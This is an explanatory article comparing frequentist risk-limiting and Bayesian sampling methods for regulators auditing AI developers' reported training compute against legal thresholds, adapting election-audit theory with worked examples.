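# Bayesian and Frequentist Risk Limits in Sample Checks of AI Developers' Reported Training Compute

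## What an inspector tests when a developer reports its training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform to train an AI model. The unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), which is one addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOP per second, a measure of chip speed that is often abbreviated as FLOPS.

Governments use training compute to decide which models fall under safety rules. In the European Union, a developer whose model crosses 10²⁵ FLOP has to notify the regulator, test the model for serious dangers and report incidents. Developers calculate the figure from their own records, so a regulator may want to check it. A full check would be slow, because a large developer runs many jobs on its chips and only some of them train the model in question. An inspector can instead sample parts of the log at random, find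 out what the chips were doing, and decide from the sample whether to believe the report.

Statisticians disagree about how to decide whether to accept a report. Frequentists limit the chance of accepting a false report, however much compute the developer actually used. Bayesians start with a judgement of how likely the report is to be false and revise that judgement as they gather evidence. Much of the relevant theory comes from election auditing, in which officials check a random sample of paper ballots against the announced result. No published proposal seems to apply this theory to AI compute, so any claim about how it would apply is an inference.

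### Two ways to estimate the figure

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives four reasons for counting the operations used in training. Compute roughly tracks capability. It also tracks cost, so the rules fall on developers with money. A developer can estimate it before training starts. Finally, outsiders such as cloud providers can "potentially" verify it without seeing proprietary information. An inspector depends on this last claim, which is the most tentative of the four. The study adds that the link between compute and capability has weakened. Capability used to come mainly from one long initial training run, but newer systems also gain it from synthetic data, self-play and extra computation while they answer users, which makes it harder to say where training ends.

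The nearest thing to an official method is the annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). It offers two approaches. The hardware-based one starts from the chips:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilization, the average share of peak speed they reached. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. In one of the Commission's worked examples, a language model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, with a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and an assumed utilization of 50%. That comes to about 6.6×10²³ FLOP (the annex has 6.5×10²³). Utilization is the uncertain number in this formula. If it were 40% instead of 50%, the total would be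 a fifth lower.

The architecture-based approach ignores the chips and starts from the model. For large language models of the standard dense design, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, a good approximation is:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training run, counting repeats. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

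Take a model with 200 billion parameters and 6.67 trillion training tokens:

6 × (200 × 10⁹) × (6.67 × 10¹²) ≈ 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 80% of the EU threshold. On H100 chips at 50% utilization, the run would take about 4.5 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for a little over five weeks.

The two approaches use different records, so an easy first test for an inspector is to check whether their estimates agree. Erben and colleagues list such agreement among the possible ways to verify training compute, along with protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. But both estimates can be right about the main training run while the developer leaves out other computation that belongs in the total.

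### What belongs in the total

Quite a lot does. For the purpose of the 10²⁵ line, the European Commission wants developers to count, as a general rule, everything that adds to the model's capabilities. That includes:

- all computation that directly updates the model's parameters, fine-tuning as well as the initial run;
- the generation of synthetic training data, unless the data are public. Discarded data count too: a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count the computation for all 100;
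- the training behind any existing model weights that the developer merges into the new model or starts from.

Developers may leave out:

- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave);
- exploratory research that improves the model only through what the researchers learn from it, and failed experiments in synthetic data whose results they discard;
- the training of a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from, a technique known as distillation;
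- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a language model's answers.

A developer's records include both training for a model and other work, and an entry can be misclassified without anybody lying. Suppose a team generates synthetic data in March and logs the job as exploratory research. In June a different team finds the data and trains a model on them. The March job now belongs in the training total, and the log is wrong unless somebody corrects the entry. Deliberate concealment could look much the same from outside, since a developer would only have to label computation that fed the model as "research".

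The annex also lets developers use any estimation method, provided that the result is, in their best judgement, "accurate within an overall error margin of 30% of the reported estimate" and they document their assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows this margin because developers may have to estimate the total before training is complete. The margin is a percentage of the reported figure, not the true one, so for a report of 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP it is 0.24×10²⁵, slightly more than the distance to the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

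### Which rules turn on the figure

The EU's AI Act has the most developed rule. Under Article 51(2), a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Unless the Commission accepts the developer's arguments against this classification, the developer must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission also uses 10²³ FLOP as a rough test of whether a model is general-purpose.

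These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures up to a recall from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of global annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can be fined just for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Judging from this list of powers, the power to demand information seems the natural legal basis for asking to see a compute log. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

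Most American rules set the compute threshold ten times higher. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high American thresholds to Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ FLOP and defines a "large" frontier developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same compute threshold (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*) and the same revenue threshold (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). All three states had enacted their laws by October 2026 (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). Of the three, only Illinois requires third-party audits (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

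There is no federal training-compute threshold yet, and people in Washington have debated where to set one since the summer of 2026. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set it at 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. It would let a Commerce Department official raise the number by regulation but not lower it. The month before, the AI company Anthropic (2026) had proposed 10²⁵ in a policy framework that would cover only developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

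In October a draft bill written by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, asked whether 10²⁵ was still the frontier and warned that the draft would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Safety advocates worried instead that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic said it would revise the text (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the proposed cutoff about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ FLOP of leading models. On 30 November Sacks argued that smaller firms would find compliance costs harder to absorb than large ones. By 4 December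 Congress had three serious bills before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) notes that none of them would override stronger state laws.

The dispute matters to an inspector because it determines which developers' reports are worth checking. An inspector doesn't need a random sample to establish that a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP is over a threshold of 10²⁵. The doubtful cases are models that developers report as just under the threshold, and moving the threshold changes which models those are.

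### A running example

A hypothetical developer reports using 0.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train a new model with 200 billion parameters, which is under the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer also keeps a compute log that records which chips each job used, for how long and for what purpose. Besides the training run, the log shows 4.0×10²⁵ FLOP used for experiments, evaluations, other models and answering customers' questions.

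The reported total is 0.2×10²⁵ short of the threshold. If the report hides a crossing, at least that much of the other work must really have been training for this model, and 0.2 is 5% of 4.0. This 5% is the tolerance: the smallest share of wrongly described work that would make the report false in the sense that matters. (Strictly, the EU presumption starts above 10²⁵, so at exactly 5% the model would sit on the line. The example treats that as a crossing.)

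To sample the other work, the inspector first divides it into units of equal logged compute. Suppose there are 40,000 units of 10²¹ FLOP each. On H100 chips at 50% utilization, one unit takes about 560 chip-hours, or roughly three days on an eight-chip server. The complete list of units is the sampling frame. The inspector draws units from it at random, each with the same chance, and investigates what the chips were doing for each one drawn.

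The slices have to be equal because jobs differ in size. If the inspector drew whole jobs from a list, a ten-minute test would be as likely to be selected as a month of training, and a developer could hide the entire 0.2×10²⁵ in one entry among thousands. With equal slices, that one large job fills 2,000 units, so the inspector is as likely to hit it as to hit at least one of 2,000 single-unit jobs.

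A unit is misstated if its true use differs from what the developer logged. In the example, a misstated unit is one logged as other work that was really training for the new model. The example simplifies the inspector's task by assuming that each unit is entirely training for the new model or entirely other work, and that an investigation always reveals which. It also assumes that the log lists every chip the developer used.

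The report is therefore false if 2,000 or more of the 40,000 units are misstated. A report that is true in this sense can still be inaccurate. If 1,000 units are misstated, the real total is 0.9×10²⁵ FLOP, and the developer has understated its training compute by a ninth. The model is still under the threshold, though, so the developer has no extra duties. An inspector who cares about sloppy records would want a stricter tolerance.

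The 5% is a product of the example's numbers and not a general standard. The tolerance is the gap between report and threshold, divided by the amount of other work, and it moves a lot when any of these change:

| Threshold (FLOP) | Reported for the model | Other logged work | Tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 0.8×10²⁵ | 4.0×10²⁵ | 5% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.95×10²⁵ | 4.0×10²⁵ | 1.25% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.8×10²⁵ | 40×10²⁵ | 0.5% |
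| 10²⁶ | 0.8×10²⁵ | 4.0×10²⁵ | none: the two together stay below the line |

The third row shows a difficulty for regulators. A bigger developer has more other work, so a smaller share of that work could conceal a crossing. The fourth row applies the American state threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP to the same developer. Even if all of its other work had been training for this model, the total would be 4.8×10²⁵ FLOP, less than half the threshold, so the inspector doesn't need to sample as long as the log is complete.

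### Two hypotheses and two errors

The inspector has to choose between two hypotheses about the 40,000 units:

- The report is false: at least 5% of the units are misstated.
- The report is true: fewer than 5% are.

A sample can lead an inspector to accept a false report, and the developer then avoids the extra duties that should apply to its model. It can also lead the inspector to doubt a true report, and an honest developer then faces a longer inspection, delay, and more outsiders looking at its commercial secrets. A false alarm is easier to correct, because the inspector can check more units, or even all of them, and find that the report was true. Once the inspector accepts a false report, the inspection is over and nobody has a reason to look again.

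Risk, in the sense that election auditors give the word, is about the first error only. It is the probability that the audit accepts a report that is false, for a given true state of the log. Suppose the inspector draws 20 units and accepts the report if all 20 match the log. If exactly 5% of the units are misstated, each draw has a 95% chance of turning up a correct one, and the chance that all 20 are correct is

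0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So the risk is 36%. More than a third of the time, this audit would accept a report that hides a crossing.

The phrase "for a given true state" is needed because the risk depends on how false the report is. If 10% of the units are misstated, the chance of a clean sample drops to 12%, and at 20% it is about 1%. The hardest false report to catch is one with barely enough misstated units to count as false. A risk limit is a ceiling on the risk in every state of the log in which the report is false, so it has to cover that case. The lowest risk limit the 20-draw audit can guarantee is 36%, and a limit of 5% or 10% requires more draws.

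In the same audit, the inspector can also withhold acceptance from a report that is true in the sense that matters. If 1% of the units in such a report are misstated, perhaps through careless labelling, there is an 18% chance that at least one of them is among the 20 sampled and the inspector withholds acceptance.

After a clean sample, a regulator will probably want to know how likely it is that the report is false. None of these numbers gives that probability. The 36% is the chance of drawing a clean sample if the report is false. To calculate the probability the regulator wants, the inspector also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution over the true share of misstated units, fixed before the sample is drawn. A realistic prior would cover many possible shares, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. In this example, the inspector assigns a 90% probability to no units being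 misstated and a 10% probability to exactly 5% being misstated.

Under the prior, 1,000 developers in this position would file 900 true reports and 100 false ones. All 900 true reports would produce a clean sample of 20, as would about 36 of the false ones. False reports would therefore account for about 36 of the 936 clean samples, or a little under 4%. This is the posterior probability that the report is false, meaning the probability after taking the sample into account. Election auditors call it the upset probability.

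An inspector who trusted developers less might have started with a 50% probability that the report was true. Of 1,000 such reports, 500 would then be true and 500 false. About 179 of the false ones would produce a clean sample, so the upset probability would be 179 out of 679, or 26%. The draws and the 36% risk are the same for both inspectors. If the rule were to stop once the upset probability fell below 5%, the first inspector could accept the report after these 20 units, but the second would have to keep drawing.

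## The case for a fixed limit on the worst-case chance of error

A risk limit, written α (alpha), is the maximum chance of error that the inspector commits to before drawing any units, and it holds however the report came to be false. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) defines the risk limit for elections as the largest chance that an audit stops short of a full hand count when the announced outcome is wrong, "no matter why it's wrong". The reason could be a voter's mistake, a software bug or deliberate fraud.

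Philip Stark, a Berkeley statistician, developed the first audits that guarantee a limit on the worst-case chance of error. The guarantee is possible because the contents of a log are fixed, even if the inspector doesn't know them. Only the choice of units is random, and the inspector controls that. So nobody has to estimate how often developers misreport or trust anyone else's prior.

People do have to trust the draw. In a 2011 audit in Merced County, California, each of the four people present contributed two digits to the starting number for a public random-number generator, so no one person could control the selection. A developer and a regulator could presumably do the same. The developer would also have to hand over the log before the draw, so that it couldn't alter the entries chosen for checking.

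The full hand count that election audits fall back on when the sample is unconvincing would be hard to copy. Stark's *Overstatement-Net-Equivalent Risk-Limiting Audit* defines a risk-limiting audit as one that has at least a 1 − α chance of correcting a wrong outcome and never changes a right one. Both guarantees depend on the full count. In the running example, the equivalent would be to investigate all 40,000 units, or about 22 million chip-hours of work. A regulator might instead decline to accept the report. That would keep the limit on false acceptances, but the audit would no longer establish the true figure.

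### How many clean units are enough

The simplest way to keep a risk limit is to accept the report only if every sampled unit matches the log. Call the tolerance t and the number of units n. As in the earlier 20-draw audit, the hardest false report to catch has exactly a share t of its units misstated. Its chance of producing a clean sample is (1 − t)ⁿ, so the inspector needs a sample large enough that

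(1 − t)ⁿ ≤ α, or n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − t)

With a tolerance of 5% and a risk limit of 5%, n is 59. If the developer had reported 0.96×10²⁵ FLOP instead of 0.8×10²⁵, with the same amount of other work, the gap to the threshold would shrink to 0.04×10²⁵, the tolerance would fall to 1%, and n would rise to 299.

| Reported (FLOP) | Tolerance | Clean units for α = 10% | α = 5% | α = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
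| 0.8×10²⁵ | 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.96×10²⁵ | 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.98×10²⁵ | 0.5% | 460 | 598 | 919 |

(The formula allows the inspector to draw the same unit twice. Ruling that out would save a few units at most here.)

The required sample size depends on how close the report is to the threshold, and the size of the log doesn't appear in the formula. Election audits likewise need larger samples when the margin is close. For audits that compare each sampled ballot with the machine's reading of it, Lindeman and Stark calculate that 96 ballots with no misreadings are enough for a margin of 5%, and 480 for a margin of 1%, at a risk limit of 10%. These are about double the 45 and 230 in the table because a single misread ballot can shift the margin by two votes.

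Auditors who don't have the machine's reading of each ballot can only look at the votes in the sample, so they need many more ballots when the race is close. On average, they need 120 ballots if the winner has 60% of the vote but 3,860 if the winner has 52%. A compute log has an entry for every unit, so an inspector should be able to compare each sampled unit with its entry, which requires a smaller sample.

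If the inspector checked a fixed percentage of the log, the sample would be larger than necessary for some reports and too small for others. *Best Practices*, a set of principles for post-election audits, rejects fixed percentages as a way of limiting risk because the sample an audit needs depends on the margin. In the example, a 1% rule would require checking 400 units. That is nearly seven times what the inspector needs for a report of 0.8×10²⁵, but too few for a report of 0.98×10²⁵, where the risk would be about 13%.

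The clean-sample rule has a serious weakness because honest records contain mistakes. If 1% of the units are carelessly labelled, the chance of withholding acceptance from a true report is 18% with 20 draws and 45% with 59. Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, met the same problem with paper ballots, where people and scanners inevitably disagree about a few marks. They distinguish audits designed to find at least one error from audits designed to determine whether there are enough errors to matter. The first kind can limit risk only if a single error triggers a full count.

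If an inspector finds a misstated unit and draws another 59 units, a false report gets a second chance to pass. A report with exactly 5% misstated units has a 4.8% chance of passing the first time and a 9.5% chance of passing at least once in two attempts. If the inspector kept drawing fresh samples until one contained no misstated units, the report would eventually pass. The inspector could decide in advance to allow one misstated unit, which requires a sample of 93, but would face the same problem after finding two.

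### Evidence that can be checked after every draw

The statistician Abraham Wald published a better solution in 1945, the sequential probability ratio test. The inspector compares two possible states of the log. In one, exactly 5% of the units are misstated. In the other, 1% are, which might be typical of an honest developer with some careless labelling. (A poor choice of this alternative makes the audit longer but doesn't raise its risk.) The inspector keeps a score that starts at 1:

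- for every correct unit, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042;
- for every misstated unit, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2;
- accept the report once the score reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a risk limit of 5%.

The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how many times more probable the draws are if 1% of the units are misstated than if 5% are. It reaches 20 after 73 draws if none of the units drawn is misstated, and after 113 if one is. A single misstated unit therefore adds 40 draws, whereas under the clean-sample rule it would have blocked acceptance. If 1% of all units are misstated, the audit takes about 120 draws on average. The clean-sample rule is the same test with 0% in place of 1%. Each correct unit then multiplies the score by 1/0.95, so the score reaches 20 after 59 draws, and one misstated unit multiplies it by zero.

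The inspector can look at this score after every draw without breaking the promise. To see why, think of the score as a gambler's money. The inspector starts with one dollar and bets, draw after draw, that the log is cleaner than 5% misstated. If exactly 5% of the units are misstated, the average result of a bet is

0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

The bet is fair, so on average the inspector neither gains nor loses. Mathematicians call the running total in a fair game a martingale. If more than 5% of the units are misstated, the inspector loses money on average. At 10%, each bet returns an average of about 96 cents on the dollar. The running total is then a supermartingale, which means that on average it stays level or falls.

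It is hard to get rich in such a game. Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939, makes this exact. If M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on are the successive values of a martingale or supermartingale that starts at 1 and never falls below zero, then

P(Mₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α

If many inspectors play the fair game and each stops on reaching 20 dollars, their average holding cannot rise above one dollar, however long they play. No inspector can hold less than zero, so if more than one in 20 reached 20 dollars, their winnings alone would push the average above one dollar. At most 5% can therefore reach 20 dollars. Since an inspector accepts the report only on reaching that amount, at most 5% of audits would accept this false report.

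The clean-sample rule lacked the words "for some n". Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic (2026), in *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities*, call a statistic with this property "anytime-valid", and add that real audits would check large batches in a few rounds. The inequality also covers checks made in batches. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, turn the idea into a general method in which they bet repeatedly against a hypothetical average and rule it out if they "make a lot of money".

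Their method also deals with a simplification in the running example, which treats each unit as either entirely training for the new model or entirely other work. Suppose the inspector can find out what share of a unit, x, was really training for the new model. The report is then false if the average of x over the whole log is at least 5%. After each draw, the inspector multiplies the score by

1 + λ(0.05 − x)

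where λ (lambda) is the size of the bet. If the average of x is exactly 5%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, whether the hidden training fills a few units or is spread thinly over many. The method needs no assumption about the pattern of errors, only that x has known limits, here 0 and 1. With λ at about 0.842, a correct unit multiplies the score by 1.042 and a wholly misstated one by 0.2, exactly as in Wald's test. A half-misstated unit multiplies it by 0.62, which about a dozen correct units make up for.

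Election auditors do the same with partial errors on ballots. *Introduction to Risk-Limiting Election Audits*, a set of Berkeley course notes, uses the word "taint" for the error on a ballot as a fraction of the largest error possible. Stark's *ALPHA* (2022) brought betting tests into election auditing and lets auditors adjust λ as they learn from earlier ballots. They must fix each bet before seeing the next ballot, or the game would no longer be fair.

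### The record in elections

Officials have used these methods in real elections since 2008, when Marin, Santa Cruz and Yolo counties in California held four pilots. Hall and colleagues, who ran the pilots, concluded that the methods were still too complex for routine large-scale use, partly because it was hard to get usable data out of commercial election management software. By 2011 the Merced audit could confirm two city contests at a risk limit of 10% from 198 of 7,120 ballots, all of which matched.

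Colorado ran the first regular statewide risk-limiting audits in 2017. Its audit of the 2026 midterms found no discrepancies (The Denver Focal, *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says*, 2026). Texas began its first mandatory statewide risk-limiting audit in November 2026, and its Secretary of State's office counts 16 states that use the method (Radcliffe, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*, 2026). Georgia announced a record 20 audits the same month (WSB-TV, *Georgia election 2026*, 2026).

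This is good evidence that officials can run the procedure, but weaker evidence that it catches wrong outcomes, because audits like Merced's and Colorado's found none. The assurance that it would catch them still comes from the mathematics, which not everyone finds convincing. Radcliffe quotes the former CBS correspondent Lara Logan, who called the Texas audit "worse than useless" and wanted officials to check every ballot. The reported winner of the Senate race there led by 12 points, so a small sample could give strong evidence, but a critic has to accept the theory to see why.

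Election audits also show that sampling smaller units can reduce the work. In Georgia's 2022 audit, auditors counted more than 231,000 ballot cards because they had to count whole batches by hand. Stark estimates that a method based on individual cards would have needed about 1,300. The same should apply to compute logs. If the inspector divided the example's log into 4,000 large units instead of 40,000 small ones, the clean-sample rule would still require checking 59 units, and each would cover ten times as much of the log.

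### A formula for inspecting chips

The closest thing to a risk limit in writing on AI compute is a formula by Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*. (Chinchilla is a language model.) Shavit's inspector looks for a forbidden training run by examining chips instead of log entries. Each chip saves a fingerprint of the model in its memory at random moments, and a single fingerprint from the forbidden run is enough to prove the violation. The number of chips to inspect in each period is

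s ≥ [log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T), where q = (H / aTC) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ))

Here p is the chance of detection that the inspector wants, H is the size of the run in FLOP, a is the number of FLOP a chip can perform in a day, and C is the number of chips the developer owns. The run lasts T days, inspections are Tₘ days apart, and each chip saves an average of f fingerprints per day. The chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating fingerprint is q.

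If the run lasts exactly one inspection period, the formula reduces to (1 − q)ˢ ≤ 1 − p. This is the clean-sample rule, with q as the tolerance and 1 − p as the risk limit. Shavit sets p at 90%, so the risk limit is 10%. The appendix derives the formula from the chance that a weighted coin comes up tails every time.

Two of Shavit's projected training runs happen to be close to the EU and American state thresholds:

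| Projected model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 280 billion parameters | 9.9×10²⁴ | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1 trillion parameters | 1.27×10²⁶ | 60 | 6,020 |

The smaller run would occupy about 3,800 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of a stock of 100,000. At one fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of those chips would hold at least one, so q is about 3.6%. The inspector must therefore check 63 chips a month, or about 756 a year, slightly fewer than the 771 in the table. Shavit seems to have used an approximation that works well when q is small. For the larger run, the exact formula gives about 45 inspections a year instead of 60.

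The assumptions matter more than this discrepancy. The inspector must have a complete list of the developer's chips and be able to tell if somebody has tampered with one. Shavit also assumes that the chips run at full speed, which is cautious, because a run on slower chips would need more of them, leaving more for the inspector to find. The guarantee covers only runs of at least 2H, since a fingerprint from the first H could belong to a run that stopped at the legal limit. To cover every run above 10²⁵ FLOP, the inspector would have to set H at half that, which would roughly double the sample.

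The hardware figures are out of date. They use the speed of the H100, and Shavit points out that faster chips make the inspector's job harder because the same training run fits on fewer of them. Shavit's staffing estimate, however, assumed chips three times as fast and 10 million of them worldwide. It came to about 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

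The formula has no term for the chance that the developer is breaking the rules. Shavit accepts that an inspector may choose a developer because of "specific suspicions", but those suspicions don't affect the number of chips.

### What the limit leaves out

A regulator who has just accepted a report under a 5% risk limit may wrongly believe the report has a 95% chance of being true. Lindeman and Stark warn against the equivalent misreading in elections. Suppose 1,000 developers file reports, of which 900 are false, each with 5% of its units misstated, and 100 are accurate. If the regulator accepts a report when a random sample of 59 units contains no misstatements, it would accept about 44 of the false reports and all of the true ones, so 30% of the accepted reports would be false. If only 100 of the 1,000 reports were false, about 0.5% of the accepted reports would be false.

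Defenders of risk limits can reply that the sample alone can't give this percentage, because it also depends on how many developers file false reports. A regulator that knew that would have less need of inspections. Under the limit, a false report has at most a one in 20 chance of getting through, whether false reports are common or rare. This seems right as a defence of the guarantee. But a regulator still has to decide whether to believe a particular report, and the risk limit doesn't answer that question, whereas the upset probability does if people can agree on a prior.

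The other complaint is that a risk limit ignores what the inspector already knows about a developer. The inspector would draw 59 units from a developer that had passed ten inspections, and the same number from one that a former employee had accused of hiding training runs.

In practice the inspector can use much of what is known. A regulator can set a stricter limit for the second developer if it does so before the draw. Lindeman and Stark let auditors base the size of the first batch on the errors they expect, and add "targeted" samples to the random one. An inspector could likewise check the jobs that the former employee named, as well as units drawn at random.

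Freestone and colleagues go further and put a Bayesian calculation inside a risk-limiting audit. Their auditor wants to confirm that a party won a majority of seats in a parliament, which doesn't require confirming every seat. As ballots come in, the auditor updates the probability that the party really won each seat and stops sampling the seats that look lost. The prior affects only where the auditor samples next. The decision to confirm the majority still depends on a betting score, so a bad prior can waste effort but can't raise the risk above the limit.

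None of this lets the developer with the good record have a sample smaller than 59. If the inspector accepted its report after 58 clean units, a report with exactly 5% misstated units would have a 5.1% chance of passing, which would break the promise. Cleverer sampling doesn't help much either. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, study searches that may have missed relevant documents. They prove that ruling out m missed documents among N discarded ones takes on the order of N/m checks, even when each check can depend on earlier results. For 2,000 misstated units among 40,000, N/m is 20, and the clean-sample rule requires about three times that. An inspector who wants to accept a trusted developer's report after a handful of checks has to loosen or give up the worst-case promise.

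## The case for starting from a prior

Bayesian auditors give up the worst-case guarantee so that they can say how likely the particular report they are checking is to be wrong. In 2012, Rivest and Shen's *A Bayesian Method for Auditing Elections* proposed that officials stop checking ballots once the probability of a wrong outcome, given the ballots seen so far, is low enough. As far as they knew, nobody had suggested this for elections before, although statisticians had already used similar methods on financial accounts.

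The argument starts from the auditor's question, which Rivest (2018), in *Bayesian Tabulation Audits Explained and Extended*, gives as "What is the probability that the reported outcome is correct?" A risk limit is not that probability. A strict frequentist would say that the question makes no sense, because the ballots are already in the box and the outcome is either right or wrong. Rivest compares this to guessing which hand holds a pawn. A Bayesian would give each hand a probability of one half, even though the pawn is already in one of them, because a Bayesian probability describes what somebody knows. In the same way, a regulator could assign a probability to a developer's report being false even though the log is fixed.

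Bayesians also object to ignoring evidence that auditors already have. In *Performing more transparent and efficient audits using Bayesian statistics*, an article from Nyenrode, a Dutch business university, the auditing researcher Koen Derks complains that auditors sample the same way every time. They might check 299 items to show that no more than 1% of the accounts are misstated, and make little or no use of what they learned in earlier years.

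### From a prior to a decision

Carried over to a compute log, which is an inference, Rivest and Shen's procedure would go like this:

1. Before the draw, the inspector writes down a prior for the share of misstated units.
2. The inspector draws some units at random and investigates them.
3. For each possible share, the inspector multiplies its prior probability by the chance of getting this sample if that share were the true one. Rescaling the results so that they add up to 1 gives the posterior.
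4. The posterior probabilities of all the shares that would make the report false add up to the upset probability. If it is at or below a threshold, such as 5%, the inspector accepts the report. Otherwise the inspector draws more units.

Take the earlier prior with only two possibilities, no misstated units or exactly 5%, and call the probability of the first one p, the inspector's trust in the report. After n clean units,

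upset probability = (1 − p) × 0.95ⁿ / [p + (1 − p) × 0.95ⁿ]

With a threshold of 5%, the sample depends heavily on p:

| Trust before the draw | Clean units needed | Risk if exactly 5% are misstated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 101 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 58 | 5.1% |
| 90% | 15 | 46% |
| 95% | 0 | 100% |

The benchmark is 59 units, the clean sample that a 5% risk limit requires. An inspector with 50% trust needs almost the same number, and a suspicious one needs many more, so a Bayesian audit isn't always cheaper. At 90% trust the inspector saves 44 units but would accept a log with exactly 5% misstated units nearly half the time. At 95% trust the prior already meets the threshold, and the inspector accepts the report without looking at anything. (Rivest's later version of the rule requires the upset probability to be below the threshold, not just equal to it. The inspector would then have to check one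 unit.)

A Bayesian can defend even the 15-unit audit. If 90% of developers' reports are true, only 4.9% of the reports the audit accepts are false, as promised. If only half were true, 32% of accepted reports would be false. An inspector couldn't tell from one clean sample of 15 which case applied.

Even so, the upset probability has a practical advantage when an inspection ends early. If an inspector with 50% trust runs out of time after 30 clean units, the upset probability is 18%. That is too high for acceptance, but a regulator can still use it. Rivest makes the same point about election audits that run out of money.

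### A prior with room for honest mistakes

The two-point prior doesn't allow for careless labelling. If the inspector finds a single misstated unit, that rules out "no units are misstated", the only remaining possibility is that 5% are, and the upset probability jumps to 100%.

A more realistic prior spreads the probability over every share from 0 to 100%. The usual choice is a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), because updating it only takes addition. If the inspector checks n units and finds k misstated, the posterior is

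Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

The two numbers therefore work like running counts of misstated and correct units, starting at a and b. Rivest calls these starting values a "virtual sample".

Strictly, the beta distribution describes a share, whereas a log has a whole number of units. *Planning*, a chapter of an online textbook on audit sampling, gives the exact version, the beta-binomial. In a log of N units, the number of misstated units among those not yet checked follows

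Beta-binomial(N − n, a + k, b + n − k)

(The chapter prints the last term as b + k − n, but its worked example uses the correct version.)

Rivest and Shen explain the same calculation with an urn. The urn starts with *a* red balls and *b* white ones, plus a red ball for every misstated unit in the sample and a white ball for every correct one. Each draw takes out a random ball and returns it with a new ball of the same colour. After one draw for every unchecked unit, the new balls and the sample together make up one plausible version of the whole log. A computer can produce thousands of these versions in seconds. The fraction with 2,000 or more misstated units is the upset probability.

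Take Beta(1, 20) as the prior for the running example. Before the draw, the inspector expects about 4.8% of the units to be misstated and sees a 36% chance that the report is false. After n clean units, the upset probability is very nearly

0.95²⁰⁺ⁿ

which falls below 5% at n = 39. The prior counts for as much as 20 clean units, and 20 plus 39 is the familiar 59. But the 20 units are imaginary. If exactly 5% of the log is misstated, the chance that 39 real draws are all clean is 13.5%.

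One misstated unit among the first 39 no longer ends the audit. It leaves the upset probability at 20%, so the inspector keeps sampling, and can stop and accept after 73 units if there is still only one misstatement, or after 104 if there are two. *Planning* points out that Bayesian auditors don't need to fix a sample size in advance, since the posterior after each item serves as the prior for the next. This holds for the upset probability, but the worst-case risk grows with every extra chance to stop. It is about 21%, instead of 13.5%, for an inspector who accepts after 39, 73 or 104 units on these terms.

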